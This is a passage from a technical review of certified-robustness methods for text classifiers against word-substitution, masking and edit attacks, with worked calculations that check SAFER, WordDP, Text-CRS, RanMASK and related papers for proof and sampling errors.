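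This dependence is explicit in other methods for text. In *Differentially Private Adversarial Robustness Through Randomized Perturbations*, Xu, Feyisetan and colleagues (2020) replace words at random under a form of privacy in which the bound for two words is e^(ε·d), where d is the distance between their vectors. They draw each word's replacement independently, so the bounds for several changed words multiply. Their procedure mostly chooses near neighbours, but it gives every word in the vocabulary some chance, because a word possible for one input and impossible for another would break the guarantee. They use the procedure to train and test networks but do not derive certificates from it.

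*Differential Privacy for Symbolic Systems with Application to Markov Chains* (2022) applies the exponential mechanism to strings of symbols. It allows every string of the given length as an output and chooses one with probability proportional to

exp( −ε · d / (2k) ),

where d is the number of positions that differ from the input and k is the largest change that the guarantee should cover. The normaliser is the same for every input, so the problems with WordDP's ρ and its candidate sets do not arise. As k grows, the probabilities become more even. Applied to a sentence with five options per word, with ε = 1 and k = 3, this mechanism would make each synonym 85% as likely as the original word. It would replace about 77% of the words on average, close to the 80% that SAFER replaces when it draws uniformly from five options. A guarantee against three swaps at this ε therefore requires nearly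 as much noise as choosing every word at random.

WordDP avoids such a term because its utility compares the network's scores instead of counting changed words. In the worst case, a single swap can turn scores of (1, 0) into (0, 1), and forty swaps can do no more than that. This reasoning is correct if the original and attacked sentences share the same list of candidates. But a deployed classifier would build the list around its input, with L determining which sentences are on it, and the proof does not cover changes to that list under attack.

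Wang and colleagues report that a larger L usually gave more certificates on AG News, a collection of news articles in four categories. They explain that more substitutions add randomness, which makes the outputs for two texts harder to tell apart. For one fixed classifier with a valid certificate, the number of certificates could not rise with L, because every text an attacker can reach with twenty swaps can also be reached with forty. But in WordDP, L changes the smoothed classifier as well as the attacker. More certificates are possible if the leading label's average score rises relative to the runner-up's, perhaps because the network also trains on more heavily reworded articles. The added randomness cannot be the direct cause, since the required ratio stays at e^(2ε). When discussing a later experiment, Wang and colleagues state the opposite, that a greater L makes the condition harder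 to meet and lowers certified accuracy, and they don't reconcile the two statements.

Text length matters more for whether these certificates are valid. AG News articles average 45 words in Wang and colleagues' data, and many of those words are probably names or function words without synonyms. At L = 40, one of the settings they tested, an attacker could change every replaceable word in most articles. If the synonym table were closed, the candidate sets would match and the certificates would hold, although a plain average would do better still. IMDB reviews are six times as long, so many probably have more than 40 replaceable words, and their certificates at this setting have no valid proof.

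## What sampling costs and how sure the answer is

Both certificates assume that the defender knows the exact vote. A program could label all 400 random versions of the review, but ten words with full lists of 100 replacements give 10²⁰ versions. In practice, the defender labels a random sample and allows for the sampling error. Ye and colleagues draw 5,000 random sentences per text.

### SAFER's allowance for sampling error

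The allowance comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which applies to the average of n independent values between 0 and 1. The chance that such an average exceeds its expected value by t or more is at most e^(−2nt²), and the same limit applies to falling short by t. A label's share of the sampled vote is an average of this kind, because each random sentence counts as 1 if the base classifier f gives it that label and 0 otherwise. The correction follows in three steps:

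1. The sample can mislead the defender by overstating the leading label's share or by understating a rival's. With |Y| labels, there are |Y| such errors, and the chance that at least one reaches t is at most |Y| · e^(−2nt²).
2. Setting this chance equal to a chosen limit δ gives t = √( (ln(1/δ) + ln|Y|) / 2n ).
3. If none of the errors reaches t, the true lead is at least the sampled lead minus 2t.

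SAFER therefore issues a certificate only if

sampled lead − 2 · √( (ln(1/δ) + ln|Y|) / 2n ) > 2q_X.

Ye and colleagues use n = 5,000 and δ = 0.01, so with two labels the correction is 4.6 percentage points. In the example with overlaps of 0.95 and 0.90, the lead had to exceed 29 points. With the correction, it has to exceed 33.6 points, which raises the required vote from 64.5% to 66.8%. A review with a true vote of 65% qualifies for a certificate but will almost never get one, because its sampled vote would have to be nearly two points too high.

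The count of errors in step 1 assumes the defender fixes the leading label before sampling. Ye and colleagues can do this in their tests because they use the true label. An operator has to identify the leading label from the sample, which might overstate any label's share. With two labels, the correction already covers this, since one share is too high exactly when the other is too low. With five labels, allowing for errors in both directions raises the correction only from 5.0 to 5.3 points.

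### Exact binomial bounds

Hoeffding's inequality holds for any values between 0 and 1, so its bounds are looser than necessary for votes, which can only be 0 or 1. The Clopper–Pearson method uses the exact binomial distribution, which gives the probability of each possible vote count. Its lower bound is the smallest true share that would produce a count at least as high as the observed one with a chosen probability. The table compares the two methods on the same example, with a total allowed error of 1% split between the two labels.

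| Random sentences | Hoeffding correction to the lead | Vote needed with Hoeffding | Vote needed with Clopper–Pearson |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 32.6 points | 80.8% | 77.0% |
| 1,000 | 10.3 points | 69.6% | 68.5% |
| 5,000 | 4.6 points | 66.8% | 66.3% |
| 100,000 | 1.0 point | 65.0% | 64.9% |

The exact method, Clopper–Pearson, helps most when the vote is nearly unanimous, because such votes vary little from sample to sample and Hoeffding's inequality doesn't account for this. If all 5,000 sentences get the same label, Hoeffding guarantees a true share of at least 97.7%, and Clopper–Pearson at least 99.9%. The difference matters for texts with many exposed words. At SAFER's default list size, Hoeffding's correction lowers the maximum number of exposed words a text can have and still be certified from 68 to 64, while Clopper–Pearson leaves it at 68.

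Halving the correction takes four times as many sentences. Certifying a review takes about 1,060 sentences if its sampled lead exceeds 2q_X by ten points, and about 106,000 if it exceeds 2q_X by one point. Later researchers have used 100,000 sentences per text with 99.9% confidence. In the example, this lowers the required vote to 65.1%, even though the error limit is a tenth of SAFER's, but the network has to label 20 times as many sentences.

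### What an error limit of 1% means

The limit δ applies to each text separately. A text whose true lead is too small has at most a δ chance, over the random draws, of getting a certificate anyway. With δ = 0.01, SAFER's test on 1,250 IMDB reviews could produce up to about 12 false certificates on average.

That figure assumes that none of the reviews qualifies for a certificate. SAFER certified about 81% of them with a CNN, which leaves roughly 240 that could have received a false certificate, so the expected number is at most two or three. The real number is probably below one. A review whose true vote is exactly 64.5% would need at least 3,341 of 5,000 sampled votes to be certified, and the binomial probability of this is about 1 in 3,000. On Amazon, where SAFER certified about 25% of 6,500 reviews, the same reasoning gives an expected number of at most about 49 false certificates, or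 0.75 percentage points of the reported accuracy.

A false certificate means that the true vote is too close for the proof to hold. The network may still give every permitted rewording the same label, so a false certificate doesn't imply that an attack exists.

An operator who wants 99% confidence that all 1,250 certificates are correct can divide δ by 1,250. The correction grows only from 4.6 to 7.1 points, because δ enters the formula through a logarithm. The required vote in the example rises to 68.0%. But if the operator draws a new sample whenever a text fails and stops at the first success, ten attempts raise the error limit from 1% to nearly 10%.

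### Predicting, certifying and abstaining

SAFER's certificate applies to the exact vote, but a deployed classifier has to estimate that vote from a sample. In the earlier example, the certified review has 260 positive votes out of 400, and the worst attack reduces them to 202. A sample of 5,000 votes from the attacked review would contain more negative than positive votes about 24% of the time, and the classifier would return the wrong label even though the certificate is correct.

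Cohen and colleagues deal with this in image classification by letting the classifier abstain, or return no label, when the vote is too close. *CluCERT* includes the same step for language models. It tests whether a fair coin could plausibly have produced the difference between the counts of the two most frequent labels. At the 5% level, the classifier abstains on a vote of 60 to 40 and answers on a vote of 61 to 39. With 5,000 sentences from the attacked review above, it would abstain about 89% of the time, answer "positive" about 10% of the time and "negative" less than 1% of the time.

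Abstention therefore weakens the guarantee to "the same label or no label". An attacker who cannot change the label may still make the classifier abstain, and someone then has to read the message or decide what happens to it. Ye and colleagues describe no abstention step. Their certified accuracy applies to an ideal classifier that uses the exact vote, and a version that estimates the vote by sampling can do worse on attacked texts where the vote is nearly even.

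Predicting a label usually takes far fewer random versions of a text than certifying it. If 80% of a review's random versions are positive, a sample of 100 almost always settles the label. In the running example, 100 are too few to certify the label about half the time, while 1,000 are nearly always enough. An operator could predict from a small sample and certify only selected texts. Some procedures use a small first sample to choose the leading label and a fresh, larger one to bound its vote, so that the choice of label doesn't bias the bound.

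Even the small sample takes 100 times as long as an ordinary prediction if the network labels sentences one by one. At 5,000 sentences per text, SAFER's tests required 6.25 million network runs for each model on IMDB and 32.5 million on Amazon. Since the sentences are independent, a program can process many in parallel, which shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the total computation.

### An error in WordDP's interval

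Wang and colleagues also use Hoeffding's inequality. They subtract

√( ln( 2C / (1 − η) ) / 2n )

from the leading label's score and add it to the others, where C is the number of labels and η the confidence level. The following check is an independent calculation, not a published correction.

The formula is valid for averages of values between 0 and 1. WordDP multiplies each sentence's score by a weight before averaging, and the weight can be as large as exp(ε / (2 · 0.63)), or about 2.2 at ε = 1. In the earlier example with "It was dull", the weighted average for "negative" is 1.01, which exceeds the assumed maximum. Hoeffding's bound widens in proportion to the range, so the interval should be 2.2 times as wide at ε = 1 and 3.3 times as wide at ε = 1.5. Keeping the published width would take about 5 times as many samples at ε = 1 and about 11 times as many at ε = 1.5.

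The effect on the threshold is moderate. For example, with ε = 1, two labels, 5,000 samples, 99% confidence and a network that scores all candidates almost alike, the leading label would need a score of 88.1% if there were no sampling error. The published interval raises this to 89.2% and the corrected one to 90.5%, so texts that score between 89.2% and 90.5% would get certificates without the stated confidence. A wider interval would fix this error, but the candidate sets of the original and attacked texts would still not match.

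The formula for the weighted score also lacks a division by n. As printed, it sums thousands of terms and then applies a correction of a few hundredths, which would make the correction for sampling error negligible. This is probably a misprint, because the proof treats the score as an average.

### Why SAFER ran so slowly

Wang and colleagues measured the average time to label and certify one text. WordDP took 6.25 seconds for an IMDB review and 3.21 seconds for an AG News article. SAFER took 230.35 and 96.68 seconds, 37 and 30 times as long. At these speeds, SAFER would take 80 hours to process its 1,250 IMDB reviews, and WordDP would take a little over two hours for the same number. Both methods are far slower than interval bound propagation.

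Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to the way SAFER computes intersections between synonym sets. The difference is probably not inherent to the method, because a program can compute the intersections in advance and store them.

Even without stored values, the calculation should be quick. If each of the 270 words in an average review had 20 synonyms, the program would have to intersect 5,400 pairs of lists, which would take a few hundredths of a second at a few microseconds per pair. The certificate doesn't require repeating the calculation for each of 5,000 random sentences, but doing so would take minutes and could explain the measured times.

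The speed-up may also come from a difference in sample counts. WordDP needs n + 1 network runs for n random sentences and SAFER needs n, so with equal samples and the same network, most of their computation should take nearly the same time. If SAFER used its published 5,000 sentences and the network accounted for all the time, each sentence took 46 milliseconds. At that rate, WordDP could process only about 136 sentences in its 6.25 seconds. Wang and colleagues give no sample counts or hardware alongside the timings, so the thirtyfold speed-up is weak evidence that WordDP's certificate is inherently faster to compute.

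### Sampling from a large language model

Repeated runs cost much more when the base classifier is a large language model behind a paid API. *CluCERT* (2026) used GPT-3.5, by then an old model, and generated 1,000 reworded versions of each input. With 2,000 inputs per dataset, one pass over a dataset requires up to two million model calls. The method discards some versions before the model labels them, which can lower that number, but its certification procedure also includes a second round of sampling.

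*CluCERT* estimates that its method processes 1,000 versions of one input about 6.8 times faster than SelfDenoise, an earlier method in which the language model itself fills in blanked-out words. Most of the saving comes from taking replacements from word lists, so the model still classifies the texts but no longer rewrites them. The method also uses the model to pick out the most informative words first, so later calls process shorter texts.

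*CluCERT* combines its smaller sample with a looser error limit, α = 0.05. Even if its intervals were valid, up to 100 false certificates could be expected among 2,000 inputs. It computes a Clopper–Pearson interval for each label at the full 5% level, whereas SAFER's ln|Y| term divides the allowed error among the labels.

The larger problem is that *CluCERT* computes Clopper–Pearson intervals after keeping only the largest cluster of similar sentences. Suppose 600 of 1,000 random sentences get the label "positive", and the largest cluster contains 550 sentences, 520 of them positive. The cluster is 94.5% positive, which gives a lower bound of about 92%, although only 60% of the whole sample was positive. Clopper–Pearson also assumes independent draws from one fixed distribution, but here the complete sample determines which sentences count. The stated 95% confidence therefore does not apply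 to the vote over all random versions, which is what the method's basic robustness theorem bounds.

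## Other kinds of noise: weighted synonyms, embeddings, masks and deletions

SAFER draws near and distant synonyms equally often, and its certificate covers only swaps from its synonym table. Later methods change the noise to lift one or both of these restrictions, and each new kind of noise needs its own robustness proof.

### Drawing nearer synonyms more often

*Text-CRS* (Zhang, Hong and colleagues, 2023) ranks each word's synonyms by cosine similarity and draws the nearer ones more often. The word itself has rank 0, its nearest synonym rank 1, and so on. The probability of drawing the word at rank a is proportional to e^(−εa). This is called a staircase distribution because the probability falls in steps when plotted against distance. It comes from research on differential privacy.

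Text-CRS sets ε = 5/s for a list of s words, so the last word on any long list is about 1/150 as likely to be drawn as the original word. With s = 250, ε is 0.02 and about half of all draws come from the 34 nearest words, compared with 125 words if all were equally likely.

The certificate measures an attack by adding up ranks. If an attacker replaces one word with its third-nearest synonym and another with its tenth-nearest, the attack has size 13. Let p_A be a lower bound on the leading label's share of the vote and p_B an upper bound on the runner-up's. The label is then safe from every attack up to the size

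RAD = max { ln(p_A / p_B) / (2ε), −ln(1 − p_A + p_B) / ε }.

Both terms assume that an attack of size r changes the probability of any random text by at most a factor of e^(εr). This is the bound of differential privacy, except that the exponent grows with the attack. The proof applies it in two ways:

1. The leading share cannot fall below p_A · e^(−εr), and the runner-up's cannot rise above p_B · e^(εr). The leader stays ahead if r is below the first term.
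2. The votes against the leading label cannot grow beyond (1 − p_A) · e^(εr), so the leader keeps at least the remainder. That remainder exceeds p_B · e^(εr) if r is below the second term.

With ε = 0.02 and vote shares of 0.99 and 0.01, the first term is 115 and the second is 196, so the radius is 196. An attacker could replace 49 words with their fourth-nearest synonyms, or a single word with its 196th-nearest, without changing the label.

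A SAFER certificate has no such budget, because it covers the most distant listed synonym at every position. If a review has 33 replaceable words with eight synonyms each, the largest attack has size 33 × 8 = 264, which exceeds the radius of 196. Text-CRS gets more natural random sentences, but its certificate only covers attacks whose total distance down the synonym lists is within the radius.

### Ranks that do not line up

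The proof describes the noise around the attacked text as a shifted copy of the noise around the original. If the attacker replaces a word with one five places down its list, the whole distribution should move five places along that same list. But a deployed classifier receives only the attacked word, and it draws from that word's own list, ranked by similarity to that word. The theorem applies only if the two lists are shifted copies of each other, and the following check, which is not from the literature, suggests that real lists rarely are.

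Word similarities come from vectors with hundreds of coordinates, so words don't lie along a line. Ranks need not even be symmetric, as with "picture" and "daguerreotype" earlier. If "picture" is the nearest synonym of "daguerreotype" but "daguerreotype" is only the 150th-nearest of "picture", replacing "daguerreotype" with "picture" is an attack of size 1. This replacement cuts the chance of drawing "daguerreotype" from 2% to 0.1%, or to zero if the list for "picture" ends before rank 150, but the proof assumes that an attack of size 1 makes no draw more than about 2% less likely.

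Zhang and colleagues set aside words that have zero probability under one of the distributions. These words matter, as they did for WordDP's candidate sets. If two lists had almost no words in common, a classifier could label every word on one list positive and every word on the other negative. The original would then have a nearly unanimous vote and a large radius, yet one swap of rank 1 would change the label.

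The noise that Xu and colleagues use for training would avoid this problem, because it can produce any word and depends on distances between vectors. Moving to a nearby word can change the distance to a third word only slightly, so the factor in the proof would hold. The radius would then be a distance between vectors, which is harder to interpret than a rank. As published, the Text-CRS radius is proved only for idealised lists, which also weakens the claim that Text-CRS achieves higher certified accuracy than SAFER.

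### Reordered, inserted and deleted words

Text-CRS also addresses attacks that SAFER leaves out, including word reordering. It divides the positions in a text into random groups and shuffles the words within each group. The radius, λ(p_A − p_B), limits the total number of places that words move, and λ depends on the size of the groups. With λ = 20 and vote shares of 0.95 and 0.05, the radius is 18, enough for nine swaps of neighbouring words. The proof assumes that each word's random shift is independent, but shifts in a shuffle are dependent because two words cannot land in the same place. If the noise shuffles the whole text, the formula is unnecessary, because every order of the same words gives the same distribution of shuffled texts and so the same vote. With whole reviews shuffled, BERT's certified accuracy on IMDB was 91.8%, about the same as its ordinary accuracy.

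For insertions, Text-CRS pads or cuts every text to a fixed length and treats an inserted word as a replacement for the last item, followed by a reordering. The noise shuffles the text and adds Gaussian noise to the word vectors, so the radius is the one Cohen and colleagues derived for images. Zhang and colleagues estimate that BERT with a radius of 2 could withstand only about 11% of random insertions drawn from a word's 50 nearest neighbours. This may be an overestimate, because the item that an inserted word pushes out is often blank padding, which is not one of the word's neighbours. Zhang and colleagues call this noise universal because all four operations change the vectors, but the same limit on distance applies to each operation.

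For deletions, the noise blanks each word with probability p and shuffles the rest. The published radius compares p_A/p_B with a number of combinations. Read literally, it would usually certify the text against deletion of every word, because there is only one way to choose all of them. A simple count gives a better bound. After an attacker deletes d words, the noise produces the same random versions as it does from the original when it blanks those d words, which happens with probability p^d. Votes against the label can make up at most (1 − p_A)/p^d of the votes on these versions, so the label keeps its majority if p_A > 1 − p^d/2. With p = 0.7, a vote of 76% is enough for two deletions and 92% for five.

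Strong Gaussian noise can stop a network from learning at all, so Text-CRS uses three training aids. It centres the noise on the average word vector, adds a small network trained to restore the clean vectors, and starts training large models from a version trained with weak noise. The first two raised the LSTM's average accuracy from 79.2% to 84.1%. The third raised BERT's accuracy on IMDB from 50%, the level of random guessing, to 84%. None of these aids affects the proof, because the noise is shifted equally for every text and the other two aids change only the base classifier.

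### Noise inside the network

Gaussian noise on word vectors leaves a gap between distances and words. Zhao, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention*, close it with interval bound propagation. Their method, CISS, first passes the text through a small network, the encoder, which turns it into a list of numbers. The certificate then takes two steps:

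1. Interval bounds give a range for each of these numbers over all permitted substitutions. The distance from the original's position to the furthest corner of the resulting box is R̂, so no substitution can move the text further than that.
2. The defender adds Gaussian noise to the numbers many times, and a larger network labels each noisy version. The formula of Cohen and colleagues turns the vote into a safe distance R. The text gets a certificate if R̂ is at most R.

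For example, if the encoder produces 100 numbers and substitutions can change each by at most 0.05, then R̂ = √(100 × 0.05²) = 0.5. With noise of width 0.5 and vote shares of 0.9 and 0.1, R is 0.64, so the text passes. If each number could change by up to 0.07, R̂ would be 0.7 and the text would fail.

Like SAFER's, CISS certificates cover an attacker who may replace every word with a listed synonym. They don't depend on how many words two lists share, so they have no fixed ceiling on the number of exposed words. CISS also propagates interval bounds only through the encoder, which avoids the loose bounds that build up in deep networks. R̂ covers every substitution in the table, so the certificate applies to words, though it shows only whether the whole table is safe and gives no number of swaps. Zhang and colleagues are therefore only partly right to object that CISS gives a radius in the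 encoder's own space and not in words.

Training adds a penalty to the ordinary loss whenever R̂ comes too close to R or exceeds it:

γ · max(0, R̂ − R + m),

where m is a safety margin and γ sets the weight of the penalty. The encoder thus learns to place synonyms close together, while the larger network learns to give clear votes. The width of the noise needs little tuning, because an encoder that doubles all its outputs has the same effect as noise of half the width.

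Zhao and colleagues report a certified accuracy of 76.5% on IMDB, 7.2 points above the next-best method they tested. They describe the noise as a causal intervention that removes the influence of style, such as professional reviewers' habit of using jargon and judging harshly. The certificate doesn't depend on this interpretation.

CISS lacks SAFER's main convenience, the ability to certify an existing model that only returns labels, because the defender has to build and train the encoder and the classifier together. Like SAFER, it needs a synonym table.

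### Hiding most of the words

An attacker may use substitutions that aren't in the defender's synonym table, so RanMASK, the method in *Certified Robustness to Text Adversarial Attacks by Randomized [MASK]* (Zeng, Xu and colleagues, 2023), doesn't use one. It hides most of the words in a text at random, labels what is left, and takes a vote over many such versions. It suits BERT and its variants because they were originally trained to guess hidden words. The certificate covers any change to at most d words, including misspellings and unrelated words. It doesn't cover insertions or deletions, since the original and altered texts must have the same number of words.

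The bound again comes from counting. Suppose a text has h words and each random version keeps k of them, with every choice of k positions equally likely. There are C(h, k) versions, where C(h, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from h. If the attacker changes d words, the original and the attacked text give exactly the same version whenever all d words are hidden. This is true of C(h−d, k) versions. The share that shows at least one changed word is therefore

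Δ = 1 − C(h−d, k) / C(h, k).

With 40 words, four kept and five attacked, the two texts have 52,360 of 91,390 versions in common, so Δ is about 0.43.

The leading label c can lose votes only among the versions that show a changed word, and only the votes it had there. Let β be the share of those versions that f labelled c before the attack. The vote for c then falls by at most βΔ, so RanMASK certifies the label if

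p_c − βΔ > 1/2,

where p_c is a lower bound on the label's share of the vote. Setting β to 1 would assume that every version with a changed word had voted for c. Zeng and colleagues introduce β to get a tighter bound than that.

### An average in place of a worst case

The inequality is correct, but β depends on which words the attacker changes. A valid certificate needs the highest β over all choices of d positions. Zeng and colleagues instead estimate the average β over randomly chosen positions. In their experiments, this average is almost equal to the label's overall vote share, so they use the vote share in its place.

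The two had to agree because every version shows exactly k words. A randomly placed attack therefore has the same chance Δ of touching any version, which makes the average of β exactly the vote share. But an attacker doesn't choose positions at random. The following example, like the other checks of RanMASK below, is an independent calculation, not a published correction.

Suppose a ten-word review contains the word "wonderful", and each version masks all but two words. Nine of the 45 possible versions show "wonderful". If the classifier labels all nine positive, along with 21 of the other 36, the positive vote is 30 out of 45, or 66.7%. For one changed word, Δ is 0.2, and RanMASK estimates the loss as 0.667 × 0.2, or 13.3 points. That leaves 53.3%, which is above half, so the review gets a certificate. But if an attacker replaces "wonderful" with a word that makes all nine versions negative,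 the positive vote falls to 21 out of 45 and the label changes.

Setting β to 1 would make the certificate valid. The table compares the votes required for a 40-word text with four words kept, without the allowance for sampling error.

| Words changed | Δ | Vote needed with RanMASK's estimate of β | Vote needed with β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 55.6% | 60.0% |
| 2 | 0.19 | 61.9% | 69.2% |
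| 3 | 0.28 | 69.2% | 77.7% |
| 4 | 0.36 | 77.6% | 85.5% |
| 5 | 0.43 | 87.3% | 92.7% |
| 6 | 0.49 | 98.5% | 99.3% |
| 7 | 0.55 | none is enough | none is enough |

The estimate usually adds no more than one word to the certificate. For example, a 90% vote certifies five words with the estimate but only four with the valid bound.

For a text this short, a defender could avoid both the estimate and the sampling by labelling all 91,390 versions, which takes fewer network runs than the 100,000 random samples that some later studies draw. The labels would give the exact vote, and a program could then check all 658,008 choices of five positions and count how many votes each could change. Long reviews have far too many versions to label this way.

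### Certified sizes that are one too high

Zeng and colleagues summarise their certificates by the median certified size, the largest d for which at least half of the test texts are certified, with misclassified texts counted as failures. They report a median of five words on AG News with 90% of the words hidden, and two words on SST-2, a set of short sentences from film reviews, with 70% or 80% hidden.

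Both figures are probably one too high. The published procedure starts at d = 0, adds one after each successful test, and returns the first value that fails instead of the last one that passed. The paper's results fit this explanation. With 40% of the words hidden, a changed word is visible in 60% of the versions, so even a unanimous vote could fall to 40%, and no text can be certified against even one changed word. Yet the paper reports a median of one word at that setting, and one word on SST-2 with only 20% hidden.

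Correcting the count would make the medians four words on AG News and one on SST-2. Also setting β = 1 would make them about three or four on AG News, where articles have roughly 40 words, and at most one on SST-2.

Hiding words hurts sentiment classification more than news topic classification. Many words in an article indicate its topic, but the sentiment of a short sentence can depend on a single word such as "love", which is usually hidden when most words are. On SST-2, accuracy fell from 92.4% with 20% of the words hidden to 49.6% with 90% hidden. On AG News, it was still 91.1% with 90% hidden.

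RanMASK's broad coverage also has a drawback. Replacing a single word in a short review, such as "never" with "always", can reverse the review's meaning, yet the certificate still guarantees the old label, which is now wrong. RanMASK allows any replacement for a few words, whereas SAFER allows every word to change but only to synonyms listed in a table.

Zeng and colleagues also attacked RanMASK with TextFooler. It labelled 55.1% of AG News articles correctly, compared with 15.8% for RoBERTa, a variant of BERT, without a defence. Under DeepWordBug, which misspells words, the figures were 57.5% and 33.0%. Part of the gain comes from choosing the label by vote. When RanMASK averaged the network's scores instead, accuracy under TextFooler was only 42.7%. These attacks look for words whose replacement slightly lowers the correct label's score, and a vote often hides such small changes.

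Another variant uses a language model to mask suspicious words more often. On SST-2, it raised accuracy under TextFooler from 12.9% to 23.4%. The certificate doesn't apply to this variant because the proof requires every choice of masked positions to be equally likely.

### Filling the gaps

RanMASK needs a classifier trained on texts with most words masked. *MaskPure* (Gietz and Kalita, 2024) avoids this by having a language model fill in the masked words before classification, so an ordinary classifier can label the result without retraining.

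They take the certificate from RanMASK and assume that the language model always fills the same gaps in the same way. This assumption is unnecessary because the language model receives the same input for the original and attacked texts when all the changed words are hidden. Even if it fills the gaps randomly, the possible results have the same probabilities for both texts.

But MaskPure also adopts the estimate of β and apparently the error in the count. It reports a median certified size of one word with only 10% of the words hidden, even though a changed word is still visible in 90% of the versions. Its highest reported median is two words, on AG News with 60% or 70% of the words hidden, and the corrected figure would be one.

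The attack experiments hide 30% of the words, a rate at which the bound cannot certify even one change. Under TextFooler, MaskPure labelled 53.5% of AG News articles correctly when it returned average scores, 69.3% when it returned the share of votes, and 84.0% when it returned only the winning label. The last two settings give the same label for the same votes, so the 14.7-point difference between them must come from what the attacker can see. An attack that needs only labels might remove much of this difference.

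### Deleting words and counting edits

Masking replaces each hidden word with a placeholder, so it preserves the length of a text. If the noise deletes words instead, it can turn texts of different lengths into the same text, so a certificate can cover insertions and deletions as well as substitutions. The edit distance between two texts is the smallest number of these operations that turns one into the other.

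Suppose the noise deletes each token with probability p. When an attacker inserts a token, the attacked text has the same random versions as the original whenever the noise deletes the new token. After r substitutions, the two texts still have a share p^r of their versions in common, so the leading label keeps at least

p_A − (1 − p^r)

of the vote. Insertions and deletions cost slightly less. A unanimous vote can therefore survive six edits with p = 0.9, 13 with p = 0.95 and 68 with p = 0.99, the same limits as for exposed words in SAFER with overlaps of those sizes.

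A high deletion rate suits long texts better than short ones. Twenty random tokens may reveal the topic of an article whether it has 200 tokens or 2,000, but deleting 99% of a 200-token article leaves only two. Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2025), in *AdaptDel*, therefore let the rate grow with the length of the text. In their experiments it is

max( p_min, 1 − k/length ),

where p_min is a minimum rate and k is the number of tokens that should survive on average. With p_min = 0.9 and k = 20, the noise deletes 90% of a 200-token text, 95% of a 400-token text and 99% of a 2,000-token text. A second version, AdaptDel+, chooses k separately for each range of lengths, using the training data.

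An insertion now changes the text's length and therefore the deletion rate, so a version that two texts share no longer has the same probability under both. Huang and colleagues sort these versions by the number of tokens they keep, which determines how much each version's probability changes. In the worst case, the leading label's votes come from the versions whose probability falls most. A program calculates this case for every combination of insertions, deletions and substitutions that totals r edits, and raises r until the leading label could lose.

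The calculation needs only the lengths of the texts and of the longest sequence they share, so it doesn't have to list the possible attacks. Both texts go through the same procedure, and the proof accounts for the difference in rates. WordDP's noise also depends on its input, but its proof doesn't account for this.

Huang and colleagues tested the method with RoBERTa on Yelp reviews, e-mail spam, IMDB and unreliable news. Compared with RanMASK and a fixed deletion rate, the method increased the average certified radius by more than 50% and reduced accuracy on unaltered texts by at most two points. The gains were largest for long texts.

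They also report that the median number of texts covered by a certificate grew by up to 30 orders of magnitude. For a text of 500 tokens with a vocabulary of 50,000, that corresponds to only about four or five additional edits, because allowing one more substitution multiplies the number of possible texts by several million.

That is still fewer than the dozens of words a synonym attack can change in a long review. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that edit distance only approximates similarity of meaning. Inserting a single "not" can reverse what a review says, and a paraphrase that preserves the meaning can take 50 edits.

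### Certificates for large language models

*CluCERT* filters its reworded sentences and takes the vote only over the largest group of similar ones, which weakens the counting argument behind its certificate for word substitutions. That argument requires a sentence that both the original and the attacked text can produce to count in both votes, but a filter that compares each sentence with the received text may keep it for the original and discard it for the attacked version. Choosing the largest group can also turn a small difference into a large one. Suppose 1,000 rewordings form a positive group of 510 and a negative group of 490. If a word substitution replaces 11 sentences in the positive group with 11 new ones in the negative group, the sizes become 499 and 501. The method then keeps the negative group and the label changes, although 98.9% of the rewordings are the same. A valid certificate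 would need a bound on such changes of group, as well as the correction to its confidence intervals.

Chen and colleagues' detector of harmful requests, also described earlier, blanks about 10% of the tokens and flags a request if about one version in 22,000 looks harmful. After d changes, only a share of 0.1^d of the versions remains in common, so the detector certifies a harmful request if the share of versions that look harmful exceeds

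1 − 0.1^d + 1/22,000.

This is 90.005% for one token, 99.005% for two, 99.905% for three and about 99.995% for four. Each additional token cuts the allowed share of dissenting votes to about a tenth of what it was, or less. The low threshold also makes false alarms more likely, since a harmless request sets off the detector if just one version in 22,000 looks harmful.

Their general method for finding the worst case could also help with Text-CRS. A defender could calculate each word's actual probability under both synonym lists, instead of assuming that one list is a shifted copy of the other, and then assign the leading label's votes to the words that lose the most probability. For a single known swap, this takes one pass through the two lists. Finding the worst combination of swaps across a whole review is the hard part.

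## What the measurements show

Researchers have mostly tested these methods to show that a new method beats an older one. The scores depend heavily on the synonym table, the size of the attack and the choice of test texts, so each score needs to be reported with its experimental conditions.

### When every word may change

In 2020, Ye and colleagues compared SAFER with the two interval bound propagation (IBP) methods, letting the attacker replace every word with a listed synonym. The table gives the certified accuracies they reported.

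| Method | Network | IMDB (two labels) | Amazon (five labels) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFER | CNN | 81.16% | 24.92% |
| IBP, Jia and colleagues | CNN | 79.74% | 14.00% |
| IBP, Huang, Stanforth and colleagues | CNN | 78.74% | 12.36% |
| SAFER | Char-CNN | 82.03% | no figure |
| SAFER | BERT | 87.35% | no figure |

With a CNN on IMDB, SAFER leads the better interval method by 1.4 points, or about 18 of 1,250 reviews, which could be chance. Switching to Char-CNN, a network that takes letters as input instead of words, adds about 11 reviews to SAFER's total. BERT makes a real difference, scoring 6.2 points higher than the CNN. This is the best evidence for SAFER's main selling point, that it can certify a strong network without using its internal structure.

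BERT without smoothing labelled 91% of the unaltered reviews correctly. A model's certified accuracy can't exceed its accuracy on unaltered text, so smoothing lowered that accuracy by at most 3.7 points, if the 91% and the certified accuracy were measured on the same reviews.

The TextFooler attack cut plain BERT's accuracy from 91% to 20.1%. Ye and colleagues conclude that SAFER's accuracy under this attack must be at least 87.35%. Their conclusion follows only if the attack takes its substitute words from SAFER's synonym table, and TextFooler's usual list is much looser.

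On Amazon, SAFER's lead of 10.9 points is far too large to be chance with 6,500 reviews, but all three scores are poor. A classifier that gives every review three stars never changes its answer, so all its predictions are certified. If the five ratings are equally common, its certified accuracy is 20%. SAFER scores only five points higher, and both interval methods score lower. On IMDB, a constant classifier would score about 50%, so the results there mean much more.

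### Counting only the certified texts

Certified accuracy is measured without running an actual attack. In 2021, Wang and colleagues tested WordDP and SAFER against one by running them on texts altered by PWWS, which takes its synonyms from WordNet. Their base classifier was a small LSTM that correctly labelled 88.4% of unaltered IMDB reviews and 91.8% of unaltered AG News articles.

Conditional accuracy is the share of attacked texts that a method labels correctly, counting only those whose clean versions it certifies. If a method certifies 300 of 1,000 reviews and correctly labels the attacked versions of 291 of them, its conditional accuracy is 97%, regardless of how it labels the other 700. Conventional accuracy counts every attacked text.

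| Method | IMDB | AG News | Texts counted |
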